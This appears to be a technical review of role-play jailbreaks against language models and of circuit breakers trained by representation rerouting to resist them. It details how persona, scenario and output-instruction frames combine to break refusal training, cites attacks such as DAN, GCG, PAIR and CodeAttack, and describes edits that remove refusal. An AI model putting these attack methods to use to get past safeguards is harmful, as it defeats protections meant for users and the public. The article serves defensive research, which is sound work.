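# Circuit breakers and representation rerouting as defenses against role-play jailbreaks

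## Role-play jailbreaks, refusal training and circuit breakers

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train chat assistants built on these models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of that prompt. A role-play jailbreak modifies the prompt by adding a persona, a fictional scenario or both. The best-known early example is DAN, a dense set of instructions for playing a character of that name, which ChatGPT users shared with one another. Over three years later, *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) still describes role-play as a major attack surface.

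Zou, Phan and colleagues at Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety proposed circuit breakers as a defense in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (June 2024). Their training method, representation rerouting (RR), changes the internal activity that produces harmful text, so that the model stops writing coherently when it starts to produce such text. The method does not specify how the model should reply to a harmful prompt. They claim that it works whatever form the prompt takes. If they are right, putting a request inside a story should not help an attacker.

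### The parts of a role-play frame

Suppose a publisher trains its chat assistant never to reveal the murderer in its detective novels. A reader asks who did it, and the assistant declines. The reader then writes a longer prompt, which first gives the assistant the persona of a retired librarian who has read the whole series. The prompt then sets a scenario in which the librarian is on stage in a village play and another character asks her the original question, word for word. It ends with output instructions to write only the librarian's lines, stay in character and answer in full. The persona, scenario and instructions together make up the frame, which surrounds the request without disguising it.

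In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four frames of this kind and divided each into a persona segment before the request, scenario text around it, and a suffix with the task, rules and output instructions. They tested all eight combinations of present and absent segments while leaving the request unchanged. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format, so that subject matter alone could not explain a difference in the model's behavior.

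The segments interacted, so one that has little effect by itself can become influential when the others are present. A model that withstands a persona alone and a scenario alone may still fail when an attacker combines them, which complicates testing a defense.

### Why refusal fine-tuning can weaken inside a frame

Refusal fine-tuning trains a model on example replies, or on human or automated preferences between replies, until it is likely to decline harmful requests. The training signal is based on the model's output text, so it rewards refusals to the training prompts without directly constraining the internal computation that produces them.

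Wei and colleagues give two reasons why this breaks down, one of which they call competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set the first two against the third. In the library example, the output instructions appeal to instruction-following, and once the librarian has begun to answer, a sudden refusal would be an odd continuation of the scene. According to Wei and colleagues, DAN exploited both objectives by combining detailed rules for the character with a demand that replies open with the character's name. They also tested a simpler attack, in which the user dictates a willing opening sentence. When they replaced that sentence with a bare greeting, GPT-4 stopped producing the forbidden content, which suggests that the attack depended largely on the opening words.

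Their other reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may handle a kind of input competently without having learned to refuse harmful requests of that kind. Their clearest example is a request in Base64, a scheme for encoding data as text. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about newer training methods, noting that safety training uses comparatively little data and tends to overfit to its patterns. Fiction is probably another example, since pretraining includes many novels and scripts, though the severity of the problem depends on how much role-play the developer included in the safety data.

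Wei and colleagues found that attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they evaluated, including all 32 from the developers' own safety tests. They tested many kinds of attack on spring 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The result therefore supports the diagnosis, but it doesn't show how often role-play attacks succeed against today's models.

The obvious fix is to add attacks to the training data. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried a demanding version in which an automated attack called GCG kept generating new prompts against the model during training. GCG searches for strings of tokens, often nonsensical, that make a compliant answer more likely. The resulting model was very robust to GCG but improved less against attacks that did not resemble it, such as those in which a second language model writes and revises persuasive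 prompts. This is discouraging for defending against role-play, since nobody can list in advance every story an attacker might use.

Zou and colleagues conclude from results like these that training on outputs creates internal states that lead to refusal without removing the states that lead to harmful text. They argue that an attacker who gets past the refusal states can therefore still reach the harmful ones.

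### Attack success rate and HarmBench

Comparing defenses takes a number, and the usual one is the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues define it for a harmful behavior $y$ and a set of $N$ attack prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's completion and $c$ is a classifier, the judge, which returns 1 if the completion exhibits the behavior and 0 if it does not. Averaged over behaviors, this gives the share of harmful requests that the model answers under the attack.

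The test set, HarmBench, contains 510 behaviors, of which 400 are text-only and 110 include images. The categories include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment, misinformation and copyright violations. A hundred behaviors are used for tuning and the other 410 for testing. Behaviors labeled "contextual" come with background material, such as a profile of a person, that is part of the task itself, unlike a role-play frame, which the attacker adds.

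Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 13B to judge everything except copyright. It counts a clear attempt as a success, so a malicious script full of bugs scores the same as a working one. This suits a test of safeguards because it measures willingness separately from skill, but an ASR of 20% does not mean that 20% of the answers would be useful to a criminal. With older judges that looked for particular phrases, changing only the length of the completion could move the ASR by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) still uses the HarmBench judge to score attacks on another set of 100 malicious goals, but ASRs from two papers are comparable only if the requests and attacks match as well as the judge.

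### Representations, directions and adapters

Circuit breakers act inside the language model. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to the token's vector. This running sum across layers is called the residual stream, and the vector for one token at one layer is called a representation.

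Some properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, a researcher can estimate the harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless content, by subtracting the average representation of many harmless requests from that of many harmful ones. The refusal direction separates states that lead to refusal from states that lead to compliance. In earlier work that Chowdhury and colleagues build on, researchers distinguished the two directions. They found harmfulness at the tokens of the request and refusal at the tokens after it, and they found jailbreaks that weaken refusal without reversing the model's internal classification of the request as harmful.

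Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposites, whatever their lengths. A probe is a small classifier that takes a representation as input and predicts a property such as harmfulness. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the compute needed to change a model. The engineer freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to some of them. These additions can then be merged into the weights, so the altered model takes no more compute to run than the original.

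### From representation engineering to circuit breakers

Two earlier lines of work led to RR. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed reading concepts from a model's representations and changing those representations to control the model. In one experiment, they recorded the representations of 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions in the open model Vicuna-13B and extracted a harmfulness direction that classified unseen instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then added jailbreaks to the instructions. A hand-written jailbreak that dictated the opening words of the reply got the model to comply about half the time, and an automatically generated suffix did so in the vast majority of cases. The direction still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, so the model was complying with requests that could be identified as harmful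 from its own representations.

The whole approach is based on this observation, which is narrower than it looks. Both attacks were short strings added to an instruction, with no persona or plot.

In the same experiment, amplifying activity along the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate under the suffix from 16% to 83%, but it also reduced the share of plain harmless instructions the model followed from 94% to 88%. Zou and colleagues also showed how to build such control into the weights by training low-rank adapters on a loss (the quantity that training reduces) computed from representations instead of output text.

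The other ancestor is an unlearning method. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from a model. They used a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of ordinary text, and fine-tuned on a loss with two terms:

$$\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_f) - (h_{\text{old}}(x_f) + c\,v)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_r) - h_{\text{old}}(x_r)\rVert^2.$$

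Here $h$ is the representation before or after training, $x_f$ comes from the forget set, $x_r$ comes from the retain set, and $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strengths. The first term pushes representations of hazardous text along a vector $v$, and the second keeps other representations close to their original values. In an early version, called CUT, $v$ pointed from expertise in a hazardous topic towards ignorance of it. In the later version, called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), $v$ is a fixed random direction.

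CUT lowered the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered its score on a broad test of knowledge by only 1.5 points. The losses were concentrated in related subjects, such as ordinary virology and computer security, where scores dropped a lot. Li and colleagues also ran GCG against a larger model, Yi-34B, on one biology and one cybersecurity question. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Two questions are weak evidence, but circuit breakers are meant to produce the same kind of gibberish under attack. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that nobody can interpret the changes RMU makes to the weights. Anyone who uses a similar method therefore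 has to test the model to find out what the method has done.

RR uses this two-part design with a different target. Its breaker set contains examples of harmful text instead of hazardous knowledge, and its retain set contains examples whose representations should not change. The loss pushes the representations of harmful text to be orthogonal to those in the original model. Zou and colleagues report that RR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's compliance with harmful requests by about 90% on average across attacks absent from training. They use "circuit breaker" for a wider family of techniques, including a probe that monitors the representations and halts generation.

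### What "attack-agnostic" would require

Zou and colleagues base the case for circuit breakers on the premise that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it", and they call their method attack-agnostic for that reason. They argue that prompts vary endlessly, but every successful attack must make the model produce harmful text, and the attacker has to keep control at every step of generation. If so, a developer needs to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs and doesn't have to worry about inputs.

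Taken literally, the premise cannot be right. Attention carries information from the frame into the vector of every later token, and personas leave marks of their own: *Beyond Refusal Patterns* cites work showing that persona traits, too, correspond to directions in activation space. Role-play also changes the output. The forbidden answer arrives as a librarian's speech in a play, which may look rather different from the harmful texts in a breaker set. What the defense needs is weaker, namely that something marking the text as harmful stays recognizable across frames and that the breaker responds to it. The resulting claim, that the defense works equally well whatever frame surrounds the request, is frame independence. It comes apart into three claims that can fail separately:

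1. The harm signal survives the frame. Harmful and harmless requests must still produce distinguishable representations inside a story, and they must do so where the answer takes shape as well as at the request. If the difference disappears there, a breaker has nothing to respond to.
2. Training attaches the breaker to that signal. The texts in a breaker set may share other features, such as a numbered list or an instructional tone. A breaker tied to those would interrupt a cake recipe and let a harmful monologue through.
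3. The breaker fires under frames absent from training. Only attacks with new personas and scenarios can establish this, and a low ASR on familiar ones is no substitute.

In their 2024 paper, Zou and colleagues limit their claim of a large gain in robustness to single-turn conversations, in which the whole attack arrives in one message, and to content that a model should never produce in any setting. The claim does not cover role-play that extends over several messages, where a user can establish the persona first, then develop the plot and make the request last.

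## Checking whether role-play hides harm from the model

A circuit breaker can work regardless of role-play framing only if the model still internally represents a harmful request as harmful when it is framed as role-play. An engineer can check this before training the circuit breaker, because it depends only on the original model. The signal of harm can be measured in the tokens of the request, at the point where the answer begins, and in the answer as the model writes it. There is the least evidence about the answer itself, which is where a circuit breaker has to act.

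### Matched requests and the projection score

The measurement uses matched pairs like those Chowdhury and colleagues wrote. An invented example pairs a request for steps to disable a neighbor's smoke alarm with a request for steps to test it.

The engineer starts with the plain requests and records their representations at one layer, over a chosen stretch of tokens. Averaging over the tokens and then over the pairs gives one mean vector for the harmful requests and one for the harmless requests. The harmful mean minus the harmless mean is the reference contrast $r$. The engineer then puts both members of every pair into the same frame and repeats the calculation, which gives the framed contrast $\delta$. The frame is identical on both sides of this subtraction, so much of its own effect cancels out. The projection score is

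$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

The score measures how much of the original contrast remains along its original direction. A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as it was without the frame, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction.

In an invented two-dimensional example, let $r = (4, 0)$, so that without a frame, harmful and harmless requests differ by 4 units along the horizontal axis. For simplicity, use the same $r$ at the request and at the start of the answer. If the framed contrast at the request is $\delta = (3.1, 0.8)$, then $\langle \delta, r\rangle = 12.4$, $\lVert r\rVert^2 = 16$ and $\rho \approx 0.78$. If the framed contrast at the start of the answer is $\delta = (0.5, 1.0)$, then $\rho = 2/16 \approx 0.13$.

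The score can fall because the contrast shrinks, because it turns, or both:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \delta\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}\,\cos(\delta, r).$$

In the example, 0.78 is a length ratio of 0.80 times a cosine of 0.97, and 0.13 is a length ratio of 0.28 times a cosine of 0.45.

A low score therefore doesn't mean that harmful and harmless requests have become indistinguishable. With $\delta = (0, 4)$ the score would be 0, but the two groups would be as far apart as before, and a probe trained inside the frame could tell them apart. A high score can also mislead, because it compares averages and many individual requests may still lie on the wrong side.

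### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Where the engineer takes the measurement matters a great deal. Chat software adds tokens around each user message, including some after it that mark where the assistant's reply begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the request with the last of these added tokens in three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Leaving out the tokens after the message lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and by roughly 15 points in the other two models. Part of the refusal seems to form only at those tokens.

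When the models answered a harmful request, its representation at the end of the request was closer to those of refused harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. At the last token before the reply, it was closer to those of harmless requests that the models had answered. Harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern at both positions.

Zhao and colleagues devised a causal test of whether harmfulness and refusal are different properties, since closeness alone doesn't establish this. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for a harmful request and "No" for a harmless one. Adding the harmfulness direction to the representations of a harmless request tended to flip the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though either direction can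 make a model decline an ordinary request.

A jailbreak can therefore work by weakening refusal while leaving the harm signal alone, or by weakening the harm signal itself. Zhao and colleagues found that nonsense suffixes and ready-made prompt templates mostly weakened refusal, while persuasive rewording sometimes moved the model's representation of a harmful request to the harmless side.

Zhao and colleagues measure this roughly with a classifier, Latent Guard. It labels a prompt harmful if, averaged over layers, the prompt's representations at the end of the request are closer to the mean for 100 harmful requests than to the mean for 100 harmless ones. Of the attacks they tested, templates are the closest to role-play because they surround the request with fixed text. Latent Guard caught every successful template attack on the two Llama models but only 53.5% of those on Qwen2. For persuasion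 attacks, it caught between 41.6% and 75.0%, depending on the model. Some of the misses may come from the cutoff, which they set at equal similarity while noting that another value might work better. Even so, the Qwen2 result suggests that a signal found in one model may be harder to read in another.

### The signal under four role-play frames

Chowdhury and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on role-play. They applied the projection score to their four frames, which present the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B with harmful requests from HarmBench and from AdvBench, an older set of plain requests.

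Without a frame, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set. With a frame, the average refusal rate over the four frames fell to between 0% and 10.4%, and Qwen3 refused nothing. The prompts use ordinary language and state the request openly, so the drop is a serious failure of the models' refusal training.

Chowdhury and colleagues then took the requests that a model had refused when asked plainly and divided them by whether the role-play frame had removed the refusal. In the last quarter of the layers, on AdvBench, requests the model no longer refused scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused inside the frame, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. These ranges cover the three models other than Qwen3, which had no refusals left to compare. The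 pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. They call this pattern safety-relay attenuation, where the "relay" is a proposed link from the harm signal at the request to the decision at the start of the answer.

The harm score at the request barely differs between requests where the role-play frame succeeded and those the model still refused. In Gemma, it was slightly lower for the refused requests. The score therefore does not predict whether a frame will succeed, though the contrast at the start of the answer does to some extent. In Llama, that contrast had shrunk to about 29% of its length without the frame, and its direction had changed (cosine 0.47). At the request, the contrast kept 99% of its length, with a cosine of 0.81.

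The high scores at the request are less impressive than they look. These models process text from left to right, so the output instructions, which follow the request in these frames, cannot affect the representations of the request's tokens. Only the persona and the opening of the scenario could have disturbed the signal there. The tokens at the start of the answer come after the whole frame and can be affected by all of it, so comparing the two places doesn't isolate a failure to pass information along.

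The main comparison also has a confound. The plain prompts included a system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, and the framed prompts did not, so some of the fall in refusals could come from removing that message. Gemma's format has no place for a system message, so neither of its conditions had one. Gemma still scored 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the confound, at least in that model.

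Another weakness is that some frames left very few refusals to compare, such as the academic frame on AdvBench, which left only four for Llama. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a common reference contrast and dropped frames with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 remaining refusals. The gap at the start of the answer persisted each time.

The choice of frames is harder to correct for. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote all four, and each gives the model a professional reason to describe wrongdoing. None is much like a fantasy adventure or a romance. They also tested role-play prompts on 50 requests per model, generating the prompts automatically with a procedure inspired by an earlier attack called GUARD. These prompts succeeded on 46% to 62% of the requests, and the successful ones scored 0.88 to 0.94 at the request and below 0.09 at the start of the answer. A larger model,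 Llama-3.1-70B, showed the same separation under the security-exercise frame, though it was much more resistant, giving harmful answers to only 34.2% of the requests.

### Persona, scenario and output instructions

Chowdhury and colleagues kept the system message the same when they tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and output instructions, so this experiment avoids the confound. The results below are averages over three models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5), both test sets and all four frames. "Other" covers replies that neither refuse nor give concrete harmful help.

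| Parts of the frame present | Refused | Answered harmfully | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Output instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% | 10.5% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 15.4% |

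The full frame raises the rate of harmful answers to 80.2%, compared with about 35% if the effects of its parts simply added up. A persona alone has almost no effect on the rate.

An evaluation that counts only refusals would also miss differences in how often the model gives harmful answers. The model refuses at nearly the same rate when a prompt combines a persona with a scenario as when it combines a scenario with output instructions, but the second combination produces harmful answers 15 percentage points more often. Without output instructions, the model more often gives a reply that neither refuses nor helps an attacker much.

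With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful answers by 38.4 points, adding the instructions to the scenario raised them by 53.7, and adding the persona to both raised them by 12.4. A language model judged the answers and marked 9,302 of its 58,496 labels as uncertain, and no independent human audit of the labels exists. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the worst case by changing every uncertain or "other" label in whichever direction would most reduce each effect. The scenario still raised harmful answers by at least 9.9 points and the instructions by at least 17.9, but the effect of the persona could have been positive or negative.

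### Editing the start of the answer

The scores at the start of the answer correlate with refusal, but they might be a by-product of it. To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the representations there without changing the prompt. They added the missing part of the contrast, $r - \delta$, to framed harmful requests. With the best settings, Llama went back to refusing 100% of the AdvBench requests in every frame. They also removed the component along $r$ from plain harmful requests, and the models then stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them.

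These peak results overstate how well the edits work, because the edits were built and tested on the same requests. The edits also didn't always work. In Qwen3, the best edit restored refusal for 99.2% of requests in the security-exercise frame but only 0.2% in the military frame.

A later experiment used separate requests to build and test the edits. The edit shifted the start of the answer towards its average state without the scenario, but left the scenario in the prompt. In frames with no persona, this cut harmful answers by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model. The equivalent edit for the output instructions cut them by 10.9 to 35.0 points. With a persona, the effects were less consistent, and in Qwen3 they were close to zero. The separation was imperfect because 230 of the 258 test pairs had already appeared in earlier analyses of Llama. Some edits also made the models refuse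 many harmless requests, so the edits are more useful for experiments than for defense.

In Llama, Chowdhury and colleagues traced part of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, the units inside an attention module that each gather information from other tokens in their own way. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs recorded for the same request without the scenario, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. Doing the same with random groups of heads didn't reproduce the drop. The heads respond at least partly to wording, so this result doesn't show that they detect fiction. Swapping their outputs between prompts that differed only in how they asked for an analysis also changed the model's behavior.

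The edits show that the representations at the start of the answer help control refusal. It is still unclear whether the harm signal at the request normally feeds into those representations, and so whether the proposed relay exists. A circuit breaker could work without the relay by bypassing the decision at the start of the answer, as long as the harm signal is present once the model is writing.

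### Harm signals while the model writes

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for that signal directly. HARC is a training method that ties refusal to harmfulness, but the measurements that led to it are more relevant here. The main measurements come from a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and they report similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared three types of successful attack: DAN personas, PAIR (which rewrites the meaning of the request) and CodeAttack (which disguises the request as code).

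In the prompt, the DAN personas kept the harmfulness direction active and suppressed the refusal direction, which matches what Chowdhury and colleagues found for their frames. PAIR suppressed harmfulness and activated refusal, which is odd for an attack that succeeded. CodeAttack suppressed both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones. A defense that reads only the prompt would probably do well against DAN and badly against requests disguised as code.

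Chua and colleagues computed new directions for the answers. They obtained harmful answers by removing the refusal direction from the model, averaged the representations over the first 32 tokens of each answer, and subtracted the average for harmless answers. Answers given under DAN and PAIR activated the resulting harmfulness direction about as strongly as ordinary harmful answers did. Under CodeAttack, the signal recovered only partly, to a moderate level between those of harmless and harmful text.

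The refusal signal returned under DAN and PAIR as well, but the model continued its answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signal comes too late to override the prompt's effect on the answer. If they are right, a mechanism that can stop the model partway through an answer has an advantage over training that mostly affects the opening words.

This is the closest thing to direct support for the premise of circuit breakers, but the method of measurement favors a positive result. For each type of attack, Chua and colleagues took the reading at the token where the signal peaked, and that token can't be identified in advance when a circuit breaker is running. They also drew their harmful prompts from AdvBench and their harmless ones from UltraChat, a general collection of chats, so the direction may include differences in topic and style that matched pairs would have removed. The choice of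 layer also matters, because the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12 and separate cleanly only in later layers.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *JailbreakScope*, in which He, Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in five Llama and Vicuna models. They then applied the probes to seven kinds of jailbreak. From the middle layers of Llama-2-7B on, the probes were about 99% accurate on ordinary prompts, but they classified two attacks, DeepInception and ReNeLLM, as safe at every layer. Chowdhury and colleagues list both among the persona and fictional-scenario attacks, so this looks like role-play hiding harm from the model. The probes classified PAIR and another attack, AutoDAN, as safe only in the early layers and as harmful by the last layers.

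However, He and colleagues took their readings at the last token of the prompt, at or near the position where Zhao and colleagues found that the model represents refusal rather than harmfulness. When they translated the directions of their probes into words, two of the three kinds of probe gave "Sure" and "certain" at one end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the other. The probes may well have measured whether the model was about to refuse. Chua and colleagues' finding that PAIR activates refusal while suppressing harmfulness fits this reading, though they used a different model.

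The token-by-token results support the same conclusion. In one AutoDAN example, the model began with an apology and then gave the harmful answer. The probe's reading was on the harmful side during the apology and left it once the harmful answer began. A probe for harmful content should have done the opposite. He et al. also tracked a DeepInception example in which the reading stayed on the safe side throughout. Because the probe doesn't appear to track harmful content, this example doesn't show whether the harm signal was present in the answer. A nested story could still be harder for a circuit breaker to catch than a DAN persona.

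Models in role-play can comply with a harmful request even when their written reasoning acknowledges the safety risk, according to Chowdhury and colleagues' account of *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026). Chowdhury and colleagues' own test is consistent with this. Inside the four frames, Qwen3 answered 91.1% of the AdvBench requests harmfully with reasoning switched on, compared with 97.4% with it off. Written reasoning is not a representation, and it may not reflect the computation behind the answer, but these results are further reason to doubt that the models comply because the frame has hidden the danger from them.

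### Running the check before training

These measurements make it reasonable to expect a usable harm signal when the role-play leaves the request visible, as a persona or professional scenario usually does. The evidence for such a signal is weaker when the attacker also rewords the request, and weaker still when the request is in code. None of the measurements comes from a model with a circuit breaker, so they don't show whether a trained breaker would respond to the signal.

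The check is still worth running on the model being defended, because Qwen2 and the Llama models behaved so differently under Latent Guard. It needs matched pairs within several frames, including real fiction and full combinations of persona, scenario and instructions, with the same system message in every condition. The engineer should take scores at the request, at the start of the answer and across the answer, and should add a probe tested on frames absent from its training, because $\rho$ misses a signal that has only changed direction. Breaking the results down by type of harm also makes sense, because Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between risk categories. A good average could therefore hide the loss of the signal in one category, such as fraud or weapons.

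## Training a circuit breaker

If the original model shows a usable harm signal inside role-play frames, the engineer can train a circuit breaker to respond to it. Representation rerouting does this with a short fine-tuning run on existing harmful and harmless text.

The model doesn't have to generate any text during training. It computes a token's representation from that token and the text before it, regardless of who wrote them, so reading a harmful answer produces the same internal states as generating it in the same context.

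### The rerouting loss and the retain loss

RR compares the original model, which stays frozen, with a version that has low-rank adapters added. Training changes only the adapters. At each step, the engineer runs samples of harmful text from the breaker set and harmless text from the retain set through both versions and records the representations at chosen layers.

For a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless text $x_r$, the rerouting loss $L_s$ and the retain loss $L_r$ are

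$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert_2.$$

Here $h$ is the representation in the original or new version, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The retain loss is the straight-line (L2) distance between the two vectors.

The table below uses an invented two-dimensional representation that was (3, 4) in the original model. The last column gives what the retain loss would be if the text were in the retain set and its representation moved the same way.

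| New vector | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |
| (40, −30) | 0 | 0 | 50.25 |

Moving the representation from (3, 4) to (4, 3) barely lowers the rerouting loss, because the cosine is still (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Moving it to (4, −3) makes the vectors orthogonal and brings the loss to 0. The opposite vector, (−3, −4), has a cosine of −1, which ReLU also turns into 0, so training doesn't push a representation any further once it is orthogonal. Length doesn't affect the rerouting loss, so doubling the original vector leaves the loss at 1, and (40, −30) scores the same as (4, −3). The retain loss penalizes every change, even one in length alone.

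The rerouting loss doesn't specify a new direction for the representation. A representation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so 4,095 independent directions are orthogonal to the original one. The loss doesn't favor directions that lead to a refusal over those that lead to nonsense.

### How the weights change during training

The total loss at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps is $L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r$, where

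$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T},$$

and $\alpha$ is a strength the engineer chooses. With $\alpha = 10$ and $T = 150$, the rerouting weight starts at 10 and the retain weight at 0. Halfway through, at step 75, they are 7.5 and 2.5. At step 150, both are 5. Emphasizing rerouting first makes sense because the adapters normally start with no effect, so there is no damage to harmless text to repair yet.

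Even with equal weights, the two losses can contribute unequally to the total, because the rerouting loss cannot exceed 1 and the retain loss has no upper limit. If the average cosine is 0.3 and the average distance is 0.4, the total halfway through training is 7.5 × 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 3.25, and the retain loss makes up 31% of it. At the last step, when the weights are equal, the same values give 5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.5, and the retain loss makes up 57%.

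Zou and colleagues label this schedule an example in their printed algorithm, so a given copy of the code may not use it. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report settings for their own circuit breakers that are consistent with the schedule. They treat the denominator as a separate setting and use 300 for Llama-3 and Mistral, which equals $2T$ for a run of 150 steps. However, they trained for 180 steps, so the formula gives final weights of 4 for rerouting and 6 for retention on Llama-3. On Qwen2.5-7B they kept $\alpha$ at 10 and the run at 180 steps but doubled the denominator, which gives final weights of 7 and 3. Runs with the same length and $\alpha$ can therefore end with opposite priorities, which is a good reason to log both weights during training.

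### Settings and how well they transfer

Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and added adapters to every linear weight matrix in layers 0 through 20. They used adapters instead of changing the weights directly because this made training more stable and better preserved the model's other behavior. They trained for 150 steps with a batch size of 16, and set $\alpha$ to 10 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. Each run took about 20 minutes on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.

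They selected these settings using ready-made attack prompts from the part of HarmBench reserved for tuning, although the training data itself contained no attacks. An engineer mainly worried about role-play should therefore tune on role-play frames and keep different frames for the final test.

The training recipe transfers to at least one other model without changes. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) ran the released training scripts on Llama-2-7B-Chat with $\alpha = 10$, 150 steps, a batch size of 16 and adapters in layers 0 to 20, and the resulting model resisted nearly all of the paper's nonsense suffixes. Other models may need a search over $\alpha$. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) reproduced the defense on six model families and tried $\alpha$ at 10, 20 and 40 to get the best available version for each.

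A poor combination of data and layers can ruin the model. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3 with a different safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and applied the loss at layers 18 to 30. They kept $\alpha$ at 10 and the run at 150 steps. The resulting model gave garbled replies to 77% of the prompts in a test of harmless requests that look harmful, often repeating a word or phrase in a loop. Wertheizer and colleagues changed the data and the layers together, so their result doesn't identify the cause. A loss curve and a low ASR aren't enough to approve a training run, because a model that answers everything with gibberish would also have a low ASR.

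### Random targets compared with orthogonality

Zou and colleagues tested whether orthogonality is a better target than RMU's fixed random direction. They compared the RR loss with an RMU-style loss and with two losses that draw a new random direction at every step. RandP draws vectors whose entries are all positive, and RandC draws vectors centered on zero.

On Llama-3, the RMU-style loss and RandC failed to converge. RandP converged, but its average attack success rate was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for RR. These averages cover six kinds of attack, including plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. The RandP and RR models both scored 8.0 on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations out of 10.

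Zou and colleagues don't explain why RandP works and RandC fails, but the geometry of random vectors may be the reason. RandP uses vectors of positive random numbers, which point in fairly similar directions when they are high-dimensional. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, the cosine between two such vectors is about 0.75. The target therefore stays roughly the same from step to step. RandC uses random vectors centered on zero, which are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, so each step pulls the model in a new direction and the pulls tend to cancel out. RR avoids this problem because it moves the representation of each harmful text away from the original one, which requires no target from outside the model.

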